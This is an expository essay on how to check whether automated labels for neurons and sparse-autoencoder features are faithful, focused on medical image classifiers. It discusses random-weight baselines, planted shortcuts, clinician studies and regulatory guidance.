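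In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original models and on versions with random weights. A language model then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and used the labels to predict activations.

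In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random models. For the largest model, they overlapped, while a control that replaced each word's input with fresh noise scored near chance. For the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. Heap and colleagues point out that similar scores do not show that autoencoders fail to find learned features in trained models.

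The labels for the random models may well be true. Many of their features were active on only one word or a few, while features in later layers of the trained models were less tied to particular words. A label such as "the word 'liver'" can correctly describe a feature that is active on so few words. Similarly, an image network with random weights could have a unit that responds to dark images. The random-weight comparison therefore tests whether a score is evidence of learning, not whether a particular label is faithful.

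Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test that changed specific facts in the model's output, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. Their other parts could still learn, so they were not completely random, but an autoencoder can evidently do well on the usual tests without finding the model's true features.

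### A random baseline for CT and MRI

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues used 909,873 two-dimensional images from 1,844 CT and MRI scans to train autoencoders on the outputs of BiomedParse, a biomedical image network, and DINOv3, a general one. The baseline was BiomedParse with random weights.

The dataset lists which of 121 organs and other structures each image shows, and this serves as partial ground truth. For each feature, the researchers took the ten top-activating images and calculated

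$$M = C \times S \qquad S = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 121}$$

*C* is the number of organs that two of these images share, divided by the number that appear in either, averaged over pairs of images. *H* is the entropy of the organ counts, which is low when a few organs account for most of them. *M* is 0.86 if all ten images show the same two organs equally often, but 0.38 if they show the same 20. The score therefore favours parts of the body with few labelled organs.

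They tried 32 versions of the autoencoder for each network and averaged *M* over the ten best features of each version.

| | BiomedParse | DINOv3 | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed (R²) | 0.890–0.941 | 0.649–0.841 | 0.587–0.915 |
| Average *M* of the ten best features | 0.036–0.394 | 0.356–0.714 | 0.038–0.202 |
| Right description ranked first | 70 of 100 | 83 of 100 | Not tested |

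The first row shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct a random network's output well. But the random network's features were of little use for recognising anatomy, with an AUC of 0.606 to 0.651, compared with about 0.91 for the full outputs of the trained networks. This is good evidence that the trained networks contain learned information about anatomy that reconstruction scores do not measure.

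The evidence for individual features is weaker. Wesp and colleagues write that the random baseline's *M* is well below that of both trained networks. This is true for DINOv3 and the best BiomedParse versions, but the BiomedParse range starts slightly below the random baseline's. There are also almost 500 images per scan, and neighbouring slices show nearly the same organs. If a feature's top images come from one patient, *M* could be high because the slices look alike, whatever the feature represents.

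*M* also does not use the label. To test the labels, the researchers took the 100 features with the highest *M* from the chosen version for each network. They gave the model MedGemma five images for each feature, with information such as the scan type and the anatomy, and it wrote a description. In a separate run, MedGemma used the same images to rank this description against four from other features. The right description came first 70 and 83 times out of 100, clearly better than the 20 expected from guessing.

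These figures describe the features most likely to succeed, since the researchers chose the most coherent ones. The test is also circular, because MedGemma wrote the descriptions and then judged them on the same five images. A description could win by fitting those images even if it did not predict the feature's activation on others.

The researchers left the random network out of this test because it lacked semantic structure. That network would have been the most useful comparison, since Heap and colleagues found that labels for random language models could score well. If MedGemma had picked the right description for 60 of the random network's 100 best features, a result of 70 would look much less impressive.

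No clinician took part, and Wesp and colleagues name expert evaluation as a key next step. The dataset contains only normal anatomy, so the study can't show whether the method would label a disease correctly.

### How far does success carry over?

Training ties each output unit to a named class, so a high success rate on output units is closer to an upper limit on the rate for hidden units than to an estimate of it.

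Planted shortcuts also tend to be simpler than signs of disease. Nicolson trained simple classifiers to recognise concepts from the activations of a melanoma network. Their accuracy was 80–90% for rulers, dark corners and dark borders, but only 60–75% for clinical concepts, such as irregular streaks. A method that finds a hospital tag may therefore still miss a subtle change in tissue.

Even training towards a concept doesn't guarantee that the result represents only that concept. In the same experiment, the direction for regular vascular structures was most similar to the one for its opposite, irregular vascular structures. Nicolson suspects that this is because both used the same comparison images, in which these structures were absent. Similarly, some Gleason features named after one structure were more closely associated with another.

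Failures on planted features probably generalize to real ones better than successes do. If a pipeline labels an obvious planted tube "pneumothorax", we have little reason to trust its labels for real drains.

### A planted-shortcut trial

A laboratory that labels neurons in chest X-ray classifiers could use planted shortcuts to estimate how often its pipeline gives a wrong label. It would start with films that show no real chest drains and paste a picture of a drain onto 80% of those with a pneumothorax and 1% of the rest. It would train several classifiers on these films, and others on films where the drain is equally common with and without a pneumothorax, so that it is visible but doesn't help with the diagnosis. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) outlines a similar comparison, followed by a study of whether people can use the explanations to pick out the faulty models.

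After checking the spurious score, the laboratory has to find the hidden units that respond to the tube. It should do this without its labelling model. Software can paste the same tube onto any film without changing any other pixel, so the laboratory can measure each unit's response directly. A unit counts as a tube unit if adding the tube strongly raises its activation, whether or not the film shows a pneumothorax, and if a pneumothorax alone has almost no effect on it. The laboratory should fix the exact thresholds in advance.

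The people running the pipeline should use their normal images and vocabulary, without knowing what the shortcut is. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that a system can appear to succeed because it has memorised earlier analyses, so the laboratory should also use new, unpublished shortcuts.

Suppose the laboratory takes one tube unit from each of 60 classifiers, and the pipeline labels 51 units "tube" and 9 "pneumothorax". The error rate is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 26%. Taking 60 units from one classifier would be easier but less informative, because those units may share the same quirks. Even with no errors in 60 units, the true error rate could be as high as about 5%.

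The laboratory can then apply its usual tests to these labels. If 90% of the right labels and 20% of the wrong ones pass, then out of 1,000 labels, 765 of the 850 right ones and 30 of the 150 wrong ones would pass. About 4% of the labels that pass would be wrong. The laboratory has to measure the pass rate for wrong labels on the pipeline's own mistakes, since random wrong words would be easier to reject. Nine mistakes are too few for a precise estimate, so the laboratory may need more classifiers. It should also run the pipeline and the tests on classifiers with random weights to see how many labels pass.

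The laboratory should repeat the trial with fainter tubes and less obvious shortcuts, such as a slight blur. If the error rate rises from 5% for a bright tube to 40% for one a radiologist can barely see, the 5% rate is a poor guide to labels for subtle disease.

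## When label and network disagree, which is wrong?

MAMMI has an adjustable constant that affects which images represent a unit. In the 2024 peer reviews published by MICCAI, a medical image computing conference, one reviewer pointed out that Kim and colleagues had chosen the constant's value by how well the resulting labels matched the expected answers on a validation set. The reviewer wrote that it is "hard to validate whether the model is wrong or the explanation is wrong". Choosing the value this way assumes that the network behaves as expected. If the "pneumothorax" output has learned to detect drains, tuning MAMMI until it returns "pneumothorax" makes its labels less faithful.

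Kim and colleagues replied that their method interprets a well-trained model, that they had scored the labels with several measures, and that the example prediction they explained was correct. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because measures that compare labels with the expected names all make the same assumption, and a network can predict correctly for the wrong reason. For example, a classifier that only detects drains will be right about most patients who have one.

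The reviewer was not satisfied either, and asked whether we should expect the network "to think like our humans". They kept their rating of weak reject but called it borderline. A second reviewer agreed that the paper had not tested faithfulness empirically and recommended rejection, while a third recommended weak acceptance. Of the three meta-reviewers, who weigh the reviews and the reply, two wrote favourably about the paper and one recommended rejection. None of the three discussed whether the model or the explanation was wrong, and the conference accepted the paper.

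### Four explanations for a low score

Suppose a hidden unit is labeled "pneumothorax", but its activations correlate at only 0.5 with the annotations marking which films show a pneumothorax. At least four things could have gone wrong.

| Explanation | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong | The unit responds to chest drains | Another label predicts the activations much better |
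| The network learned the concept badly | The unit responds to large collapsed lungs and misses small ones | The misses follow a pattern, such as size |
| The annotations are wrong | The annotator or labelling model overlooks small collapsed lungs | A more careful reader finds the disease on films marked as clear |
| The unit has no single concept | The unit responds to collapsed lungs and to pacemakers | The active films form unrelated groups |

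When a hidden unit disagrees with its label and the annotations are right, the label is always wrong, because nobody gave the unit a task that it could do badly. If a unit labeled "pneumothorax" responds only to large collapsed lungs, for example, the label is too broad, and "large pneumothorax" would be faithful.

Unlike hidden units, each output unit has a finding that developers chose for it. If the "pneumothorax" output responds to chest drains, the label "chest drain" is correct and the fault is in the network. We shouldn't expect the network to reason like a human, and a good labelling method shouldn't depend on it doing so.

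### Finding out whether the annotations are at fault

The third explanation is easier to test with numbers. Let *u* be the correlation between the unit's activations and the true presence of the disease, and *v* the correlation between a vision-language model's annotations and the truth. If the unit and the model make errors independently, the correlation between the activations and the annotations is *u* × *v*. An observed correlation of 0.5 could come from a perfect unit (*u* = 1) and poor annotations (*v* = 0.5), from the reverse, or from a mediocre unit and mediocre annotations at about 0.71 each.

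A third source, such as a radiologist whose marks correlate at *r* with the truth, makes it possible to separate them. There are now three observed correlations and three unknowns, and

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{r_{UV}\; r_{UR}}{r_{VR}}}$$

where *r*<sub>UV</sub> is the observed correlation between unit and vision-language model, and the other two are named in the same way. The formulas for *v* and *r* have the same form.

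For example, suppose the true values are 0.60 for the unit, 0.70 for the vision-language model and 0.90 for the radiologist. With independent errors, the observed correlations are 0.42, 0.54 and 0.63, and the formula recovers the true values. Now suppose the unit and the vision-language model both tend to score drains as the disease, which raises the correlation between them from 0.42 to 0.62.

| | True value | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with the shared error |
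|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Vision-language model | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Radiologist | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

The radiologist is still the most accurate of the three but now seems much worse than the vision-language model, because the other two sources make the same mistake and the majority answer is treated as correct.

A high score can therefore mean that the network and the labelling model share an error. This is a realistic risk because both often learn from the same kind of films, or even from the same public collections. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* included two configurations in which the network under study was part of the labelling model, so the two must have shared many errors. A radiologist's reading is valuable here mainly because a radiologist is likely to make different mistakes from a network, even if just as many.

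### Units that respond to something without a name

A unit might also respond to a single thing that medicine has no word for. Every label on the list would then fail, and a researcher could easily mistake the unit for a polysemantic one.

The label may have been wrong for the best-known polysemantic neuron, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars in an image network. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Nick Cammarata, who helped make the neuron famous, now thinks it detects a single feature, a V-shaped contour found in both kinds of image. The neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes reduce its activation. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's advice for such cases, which is to ask how you would describe the neuron if you couldn't use groups of nouns.

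That advice is hard to reconcile with MAMMI, which uses only nouns. Kim and colleagues justified this in their reply to the reviewers by saying that neurons in deep layers represent high-level objects, which nouns can describe. But Cammarata reports more than a hundred neurons in the same image network that respond to a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. A chest X-ray network could similarly have a neuron that responds to how a boundary curves, whether it belongs to the heart, the diaphragm or a mass.

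Clinicians can help test for such a unit without naming it. Researchers would sort the unit's active films into groups that look different. They would show readers films from one group and some inactive films, then ask them to pick the active film from each of 20 new pairs, where the active films all come from the other groups. A reader who guessed would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. If readers do well, the groups share something visible, even if nobody can put it into words. Testing readers on groups they haven't seen is essential, because otherwise they could do well by memorising two unrelated patterns.

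If readers do badly on the sorting test, the unit may be polysemantic, or it may respond to something that people can't see. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. The second may apply to the leukaemia features that specialists did not recognise in the CytoSAE study.

### Can several imperfect tests support one another?

Psychologists had a similar problem long before neural networks. No one can observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so tests of them can't be checked against a known right answer. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed checking many predictions at once. A theory of anxiety predicts how anxious people will behave in various situations, and a test of anxiety gains support when people who score high on it behave that way. When a prediction fails, they wrote, the test may not measure the trait, the theory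 may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. The reviewer of MAMMI faced the same ambiguity.

One failed prediction rarely shows what is wrong, but a pattern of failures can. If the label "pneumothorax" is correct, a unit should be active on untreated patients, become inactive when the lung re-expands, and be more active when there is more air around the lung. The drain unit fails all three predictions. Wrong annotations might explain one of these failures, but the label "chest drain" explains them all.

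Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added a second requirement in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). They proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree more closely than measurements of different traits do (discriminant validity). If questionnaire scores for two different traits agree more with each other than with observers' ratings of the same traits, the scores probably reflect the questionnaire format more than the traits.

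Unit labels often get the first kind of check but not the second. In the hospital from the earlier examples, the drain unit's activations correlate at 0.51 with pneumothorax, which looks like decent support for the label "pneumothorax". But they correlate at 1 with drains, so the label fails once drains are included in the comparison. A labelling model can fail in the same way. Suppose its scores for "pneumothorax" and "chest drain" correlate at 0.75 with each other, but each correlates at only 0.5 with a radiologist's marks for the same concept. We can't use such a model to determine which of the two concepts a unit follows.

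### How much do three passes prove?

Suppose a label has an even chance of being faithful, and each available test passes 90% of faithful labels and 30% of unfaithful ones. A pass is three times as likely for a faithful label, so it multiplies the odds by 3. If the tests err independently, *k* passes give

$$\text{odds} = 1 \times \left(\frac{0.9}{0.3}\right)^k$$

Three passes give odds of 27 to 1, or a 96% chance that the label is faithful.

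But suppose all three tests use the same vision-language model to decide what the images show, and always err together. Passing the second and third tests then adds no evidence. The odds that the label is right stay at 3 to 1, so one in four labels that pass all three tests is wrong, instead of one in 28.

Partial dependence also makes passing the tests much weaker evidence. If the tests err together for a fifth of labels and independently for the rest, a label that passes all three has about a 90% chance of being faithful, and the share of wrong labels among those that pass almost triples compared with fully independent tests. The result also depends on how many of the pipeline's labels are faithful to begin with. If only 30% are, a label that passes all three tests has a 92% chance of being faithful when the tests are independent, but 56% when they are fully dependent.

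A failure counts for more than a pass in this example. Faithful labels fail a test 10% of the time and unfaithful ones 70%, so one failure divides the odds that a label is faithful by 7. A label with two independent passes and one failure has only a 56% chance of being faithful. Researchers who report only the tests a label passed can therefore mislead readers badly.

Using a different model for each test doesn't guarantee that the tests are independent either. The drain unit's false label can pass a prediction test on active and random films, radiologists' review of the top films, and an ablation. The first test relies on a formula, the second on people and the third on the network itself, but all three err because most films with a drain also show a collapsed lung.

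One targeted test can provide stronger evidence than several general ones. If the test uses films where the label and its best rival predict different results, 90% of faithful labels might pass but only 3% of unfaithful ones. A single pass would then give odds of 30 to 1, slightly better than passing three independent, weaker tests. Researchers can avoid assuming independence by running all their tests on networks with planted shortcuts and counting how many wrong labels pass every test.

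### Features that change between training runs

The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend partly on the random seed that sets its starting weights, so our assumption that a unit is a fixed thing with a right label is only partly true for them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the seed. For one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found the same instability in several layers of three language models and with two datasets.

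TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, depended more on the seed than an older type that penalises total activation. The difference remained when Paulo and Belrose compared autoencoders with equally few active features. They conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to break down a layer's activity but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

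The labels can still be faithful, because each feature is a definite function of the image once training has finished, and a label can describe that function well or badly. But conclusions about the network can depend on which autoencoder was used. Suppose one autoencoder has a feature for "pneumothorax with a drain", while another, trained on the same chest X-ray network, has separate features for drains and for collapsed lungs. All three labels could be faithful, yet a developer who had trained only the first autoencoder might report that the network doesn't distinguish the disease from its treatment, while a developer with the second might report that it does.

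A laboratory could train several autoencoders and trust only the features that recur. This seems sensible for claims about the network. However, when Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data, most of the autoencoders found little beyond the most common features. If common features also recur more often, this filter would mostly remove the rare findings. A recurring feature can also be mislabelled every time, since the same labelling model would be given similar images in each run.

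Neurons don't have this problem because they are parts of the network. But their labels apply only to one trained network, so a developer who retrains it has to label the new neurons from scratch.

### Do most neurons have one main job?

If nearly all neurons have a single meaning, a low score points to a wrong label or bad annotations. If many don't, the search for one right label will often fail.

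The evidence that superposition causes polysemantic neurons is incomplete, though it has long been the main explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls it a hypothesis in large language models and notes that finding polysemantic neurons doesn't prove it. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), polysemantic units also appear in models with spare capacity, and no one has measured how much each possible cause contributes in a trained model. In *MonoQPM* (2026), the features of an interpretable image classifier still seemed polysemantic, even though the researchers could rule out superposition as a complication.

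In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic examples of polysemantic neurons. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata thinks that most neurons that look polysemantic have grown related offshoots. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

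The evidence comes mostly from language models, but the essay also covers InceptionV1, the everyday-image network that contains the cat and car neuron. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same. That is encouraging for medical image networks, though it also suggests the answer depends on the architecture. When Cammarata retrained the original design, the deep layers were still messy. No similar audit of a chest X-ray or mammography network appears to exist.

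In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a different language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in more detail. They found that most of its neurons had either one mode, meaning a group of related functions, or one mode that mattered far more than the others. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

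Random text is an easy comparison, however. On a similar mix of active and random films, even the false label "pneumothorax" would predict the drain unit's activity with 94% accuracy. In harder tests, Tigges and colleagues used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). This shows that the descriptions capture something that strongly activates the neurons, but other things may activate them too.

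*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), work done for Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what each neuron adds to a language model's output instead of what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention "John".

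By this approach, "pneumothorax" is a good description of the drain unit because the unit raises the pneumothorax score, while "chest drain" correctly describes what activates it. Two labelling methods could therefore give the same unit different labels and both be right, as long as each label is marked as describing either the unit's effect or what activates it. A clinician might otherwise mistake a label for the unit's effect for a description of the patient's film. The 1% figure also doesn't show whether a neuron adds different concepts on different occasions.

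### The case against

According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall view of interpretability. He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he also worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that their account is complete.

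Cammarata concedes part of this, writing that the share of neurons with one job depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers one thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, is weakly active on stories about other voyages and on steam engines. That is reasonable when the aim is to understand a network in general, but a medical label has to meet a stricter standard. A unit that is strongly active on collapsed lungs and weakly active on drains would have one main job, but it could still raise the pneumothorax score of a patient whose lung has healed but who still has a drain in place.

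A broad description can also be too easy to find. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions one neuron in another image network, ResNet50, that responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another that responds to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. A determined reader could probably find something each set has in common. The V-shape explanation is more convincing because it predicts how the V-shape neuron responds to images outside the original set. Hindustan Times reports that this neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

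The increase in the share of neurons that can be interpreted is hard to judge. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. thezvi objects that the rise from 1.7% to 90% compares different models. Hindustan Times gives a closer comparison, reporting that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons in the same model, GPT-2 XL. That is still a large increase, but the tools and the standard for success have also changed.

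Others have questioned how simple the overall picture is. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's selectable parts raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same error limit to 23 language models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If 1% of the labels for those 286,000 neurons were wrong, an explanation of a single token could include nearly 3,000 wrong labels. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% claim itself but plans to.

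A middle position is that a neuron's meaning depends on how active it is. Haider et al. (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, link concepts to ranges of activation within individual neurons in language models. Changing only the relevant range altered the target concept and damaged other concepts much less than switching off the whole neuron. If neurons in medical models behave similarly, a label might be faithful above some level of activation and wrong below it. Researchers should then report that level with the label and test weaker activations separately before counting a poor overall score against the label.

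## What use is an unverified explanation in the clinic?

Most labels of hidden units have passed few of the tests described so far. This matters more when a doctor reads the label than when a developer does. A wrong label may waste a developer's afternoon, but if it appears beside a diagnosis, it may lead a doctor to miss a collapsed lung.

### The case for testing performance instead

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current explanations can't justify a decision about a single patient. They think doctors should trust a system because it has done well in thorough tests, not because it comes with explanations.

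Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, take the argument seriously but reject its conclusion. The argument is that explanations can help describe how a model behaves over many patients, but for one patient the user often can't tell whether the explanation makes sense and has to rely on intuition. Cinà and colleagues accept that this is a real risk with images. A heatmap highlights the areas of an image that most influenced the output. If it highlights a kidney, the doctor recognises a kidney, but the network may have responded to something else in the same place. The heatmap may also highlight the wrong place, since heatmaps did worse than clinicians in a comparison described in Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*.

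A heatmap over the edge of a lung doesn't show whether the network responded to the air or to the drain. A unit label is meant to name what the network responded to, but if a unit that responds to the drain is labeled "pneumothorax", the radiologist is told wrongly that it responded to the air. An unverified label can therefore mislead more than a heatmap does.

Babic and colleagues criticized explanations added to a finished black box in *Science* in 2021. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they think these explanations give users a false impression of understanding the model, which they call "ersatz understanding".

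Other critics point out that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective. Cinà and colleagues reply that an X-ray machine is a better comparison. Only specialists may operate one, and they have to know something about how it works because it can fail in ways they need to control.

### What performance tests miss

One reply to the sceptics is that a performance test covers only the patients in it. Suppose a classifier reports a pneumothorax whenever the drain unit is active. In the second of the two hypothetical hospitals, where 240 of the 300 patients with a pneumothorax have a drain, it detects 80% of the cases, and 96% of its alarms are correct. In the first hospital, where only 90 of the 300 have a drain, it detects 30%. A company that tested the classifier only in the second hospital would get good results and not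 discover that it is dangerous to use in the first.

The sceptics can answer that this calls for more testing, which is partly right. A test at the first hospital would expose the problem, but Marconi and Cabitza (2025) reviewed medical AI research and found that studies rarely include external validation, which means testing on data from outside the source used for development.

The second hospital could also find the fault in its own films by testing the classifier separately on patients with and without drains, since it misses all 60 of the untreated patients. Someone has to think of splitting the films that way, and an unverified explanation can suggest it. If a labelling method returns "chest drain" for a unit that strongly affects the pneumothorax score, the developer can check performance on patients without drains the same day. The performance test then provides the evidence, so it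 does no harm if the label was only a guess.

Such ideas can also come from reading through a network's errors, which is how a radiologist noticed the real drain problem. But that took medical knowledge and a set of errors to look at, and a test set with very few untreated patients might not have shown the pattern. Nicolson's planted shortcut barely changed the average AUC but showed up clearly in the explanations.

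Cinà and colleagues also argue that clinical trials are slow and expensive, often enrol unrepresentative patients, and can soon be out of date. Developers could use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before a trial begins, or to decide which patient characteristics to balance between its groups. Neither use replaces the trial, and Cinà and colleagues don't suggest that it should.

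### Building the explanation into the model

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should build models that people can follow from the start. She reasons that if an explanation fully matched what a black box computes, the black box would be unnecessary. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, compares this strategy with explaining black boxes and with relying on their tested performance. Grote considers opacity a problem to the extent that it makes a model less likely to work on new patients or makes doctors worse at working with it.

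The proposal to use interpretable models is strongest for tables of clinical data. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke prediction model by Letham and colleagues that used inputs with clear meanings, matched the most accurate machine learning methods, and was as easy to read as an ordinary clinical score. Although Cinà and colleagues defend explanation, they agree with Rudin in recommending simple models whenever possible. HealthExec reports that Babic and colleagues would even give up some accuracy for an interpretable model where procedural fairness matters.

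Images are harder to explain because a pixel has no medical meaning. Concept bottleneck models address this by computing the diagnosis from scores for named concepts. But a neural network still produces those scores, so a score named "pneumothorax" may respond to the chest drain used to treat it, and its name needs the same checks as any other label.

Rudin's approach makes the use claim easier to check. If the diagnosis depends only on the named scores, which isn't true of every bottleneck design, anyone can see how much each score contributed, so the use claim needs much less testing. The activation and meaning claims still need full testing.

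### Experiments with clinicians

The sceptics' worry about single decisions is partly about how people behave, so researchers can test it. In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians to diagnose nine written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that the participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. It also reports that 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations, which highlighted parts of the chest X-ray, and 231 saw predictions alone.

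According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), clinicians who saw a standard model's predictions with explanations were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than they were without AI. That gain includes the benefit of the predictions themselves. When the model was systematically biased, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and the explanations did not reduce the harm.

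The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes biased models whose explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These explanations weren't misleading in the way the drain unit's label is. A clinician who understood the highlighting could have seen that something was wrong, but most apparently didn't act on it. Even a faithful explanation may therefore fail to protect patients. The words "low bone density" might have worked better than a coloured patch over the bones, but we can't tell from this study.

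Heatmaps also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review. The surgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first unaided, then with an AI prediction, then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with both. The gain from adding the heatmap was about seven more correct answers in 875 readings and was not statistically significant. The reviewers rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those they assessed, as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight was a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heatmaps as easy to understand and trustworthy, but such ratings measure only plausibility.

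The most encouraging result comes from skin cancer diagnosis. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with plain AI support and 82.7% with explanations. These explanations named features that dermatologists look for and showed where they were, so they resemble neuron labels more than an ordinary heatmap does, but they did not label hidden units. Individual results varied widely, with 34 dermatologists improving, 20 getting worse and 22 staying the same. If improving and getting worse were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 20 would occur about 8% of the time. The study's own test, which also uses the size of each change, gave a *p*-value of 0.013.

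The most important case for safety is when the AI is wrong. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), participants identified genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. Some saw only the AI's predictions, while others also saw highlighted regions.

| AI prediction | Change in confidence, prediction alone | Change in confidence, regions highlighted |
|---|---|---|
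| Correct | +0.296 | +0.409 |
| Incorrect | −0.056 | −0.154 |

The highlighted regions were associated with more confidence in correct predictions and less in wrong ones, which is the desired result. But the standard errors are large, and the researchers call for a bigger study to confirm the pattern.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, also reports mixed results. In one clinician study, explanations helped participants accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. But the review also lists that study among three in which clinicians sometimes relied too much on the AI, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short.

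All these experiments compare having an explanation with not having one. To find out whether faithfulness matters to the user, researchers have to compare true explanations with false ones while keeping the AI's advice the same. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind with ten cases. Clinicians chose an insulin dose on their own, then with the AI's suggested dose, then with an explanation listing how much each patient characteristic had contributed to that suggestion. The researchers had shuffled the contributions among the characteristics without telling the clinicians.

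This is a good design, but the errors it tests are easier to notice than those that unit labels are likely to contain. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations matched a plausible clinical situation, so an alert doctor had a chance of noticing them. By contrast, the label "pneumothorax" for the drain unit is false but plausible. None of the experiments above tested labels of hidden units.

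### What regulators ask for

None of the main US and EU rules on medical AI requires a company to show that an explanation is faithful.

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, but the law exempts software that gives recommendations to health professionals if it meets four criteria. The fourth requires that professionals can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. For this criterion, the final version of FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends a plain-language account of how the algorithm works, the data behind it and the results of its clinical validation. It also recommends providing relevant information about the patient, including missing or unexpected inputs, and notes that showing how the logic applied to that patient is helpful. It doesn't ask for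 evidence that the software used the stated logic.

A chest X-ray classifier remains a regulated device however good its explanations are, because the first criterion of this exemption rules out software that analyses medical images.

The most relevant text for AI devices is FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which was still a draft in July 2026. The final version is on FDA's B-list of lower-priority guidance topics. In the draft, FDA warns that explanation tools could "significantly mislead users" if companies don't design them well and validate them for their intended users. It therefore says companies should develop and validate these tools "through appropriate testing".

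This is the closest any of these texts comes to addressing faithfulness, but it doesn't specify what type of test to use. A company could show that radiologists understand its labels and make better decisions with them, but never check whether the labels describe the network. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system of highlighted words would pass such a test.

The draft is much more specific about performance. FDA recommends reporting results separately by patient characteristics such as sex, age, race, ethnicity and disease severity, and by hospital site and equipment. Treatment is not among its examples, so a company could follow the list and never compare patients with and without a drain. FDA also accepts that testing before release may not fully control the risks, because patients and equipment change, and it encourages companies to monitor performance afterwards. It doesn't generally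 require a monitoring plan for a device cleared through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

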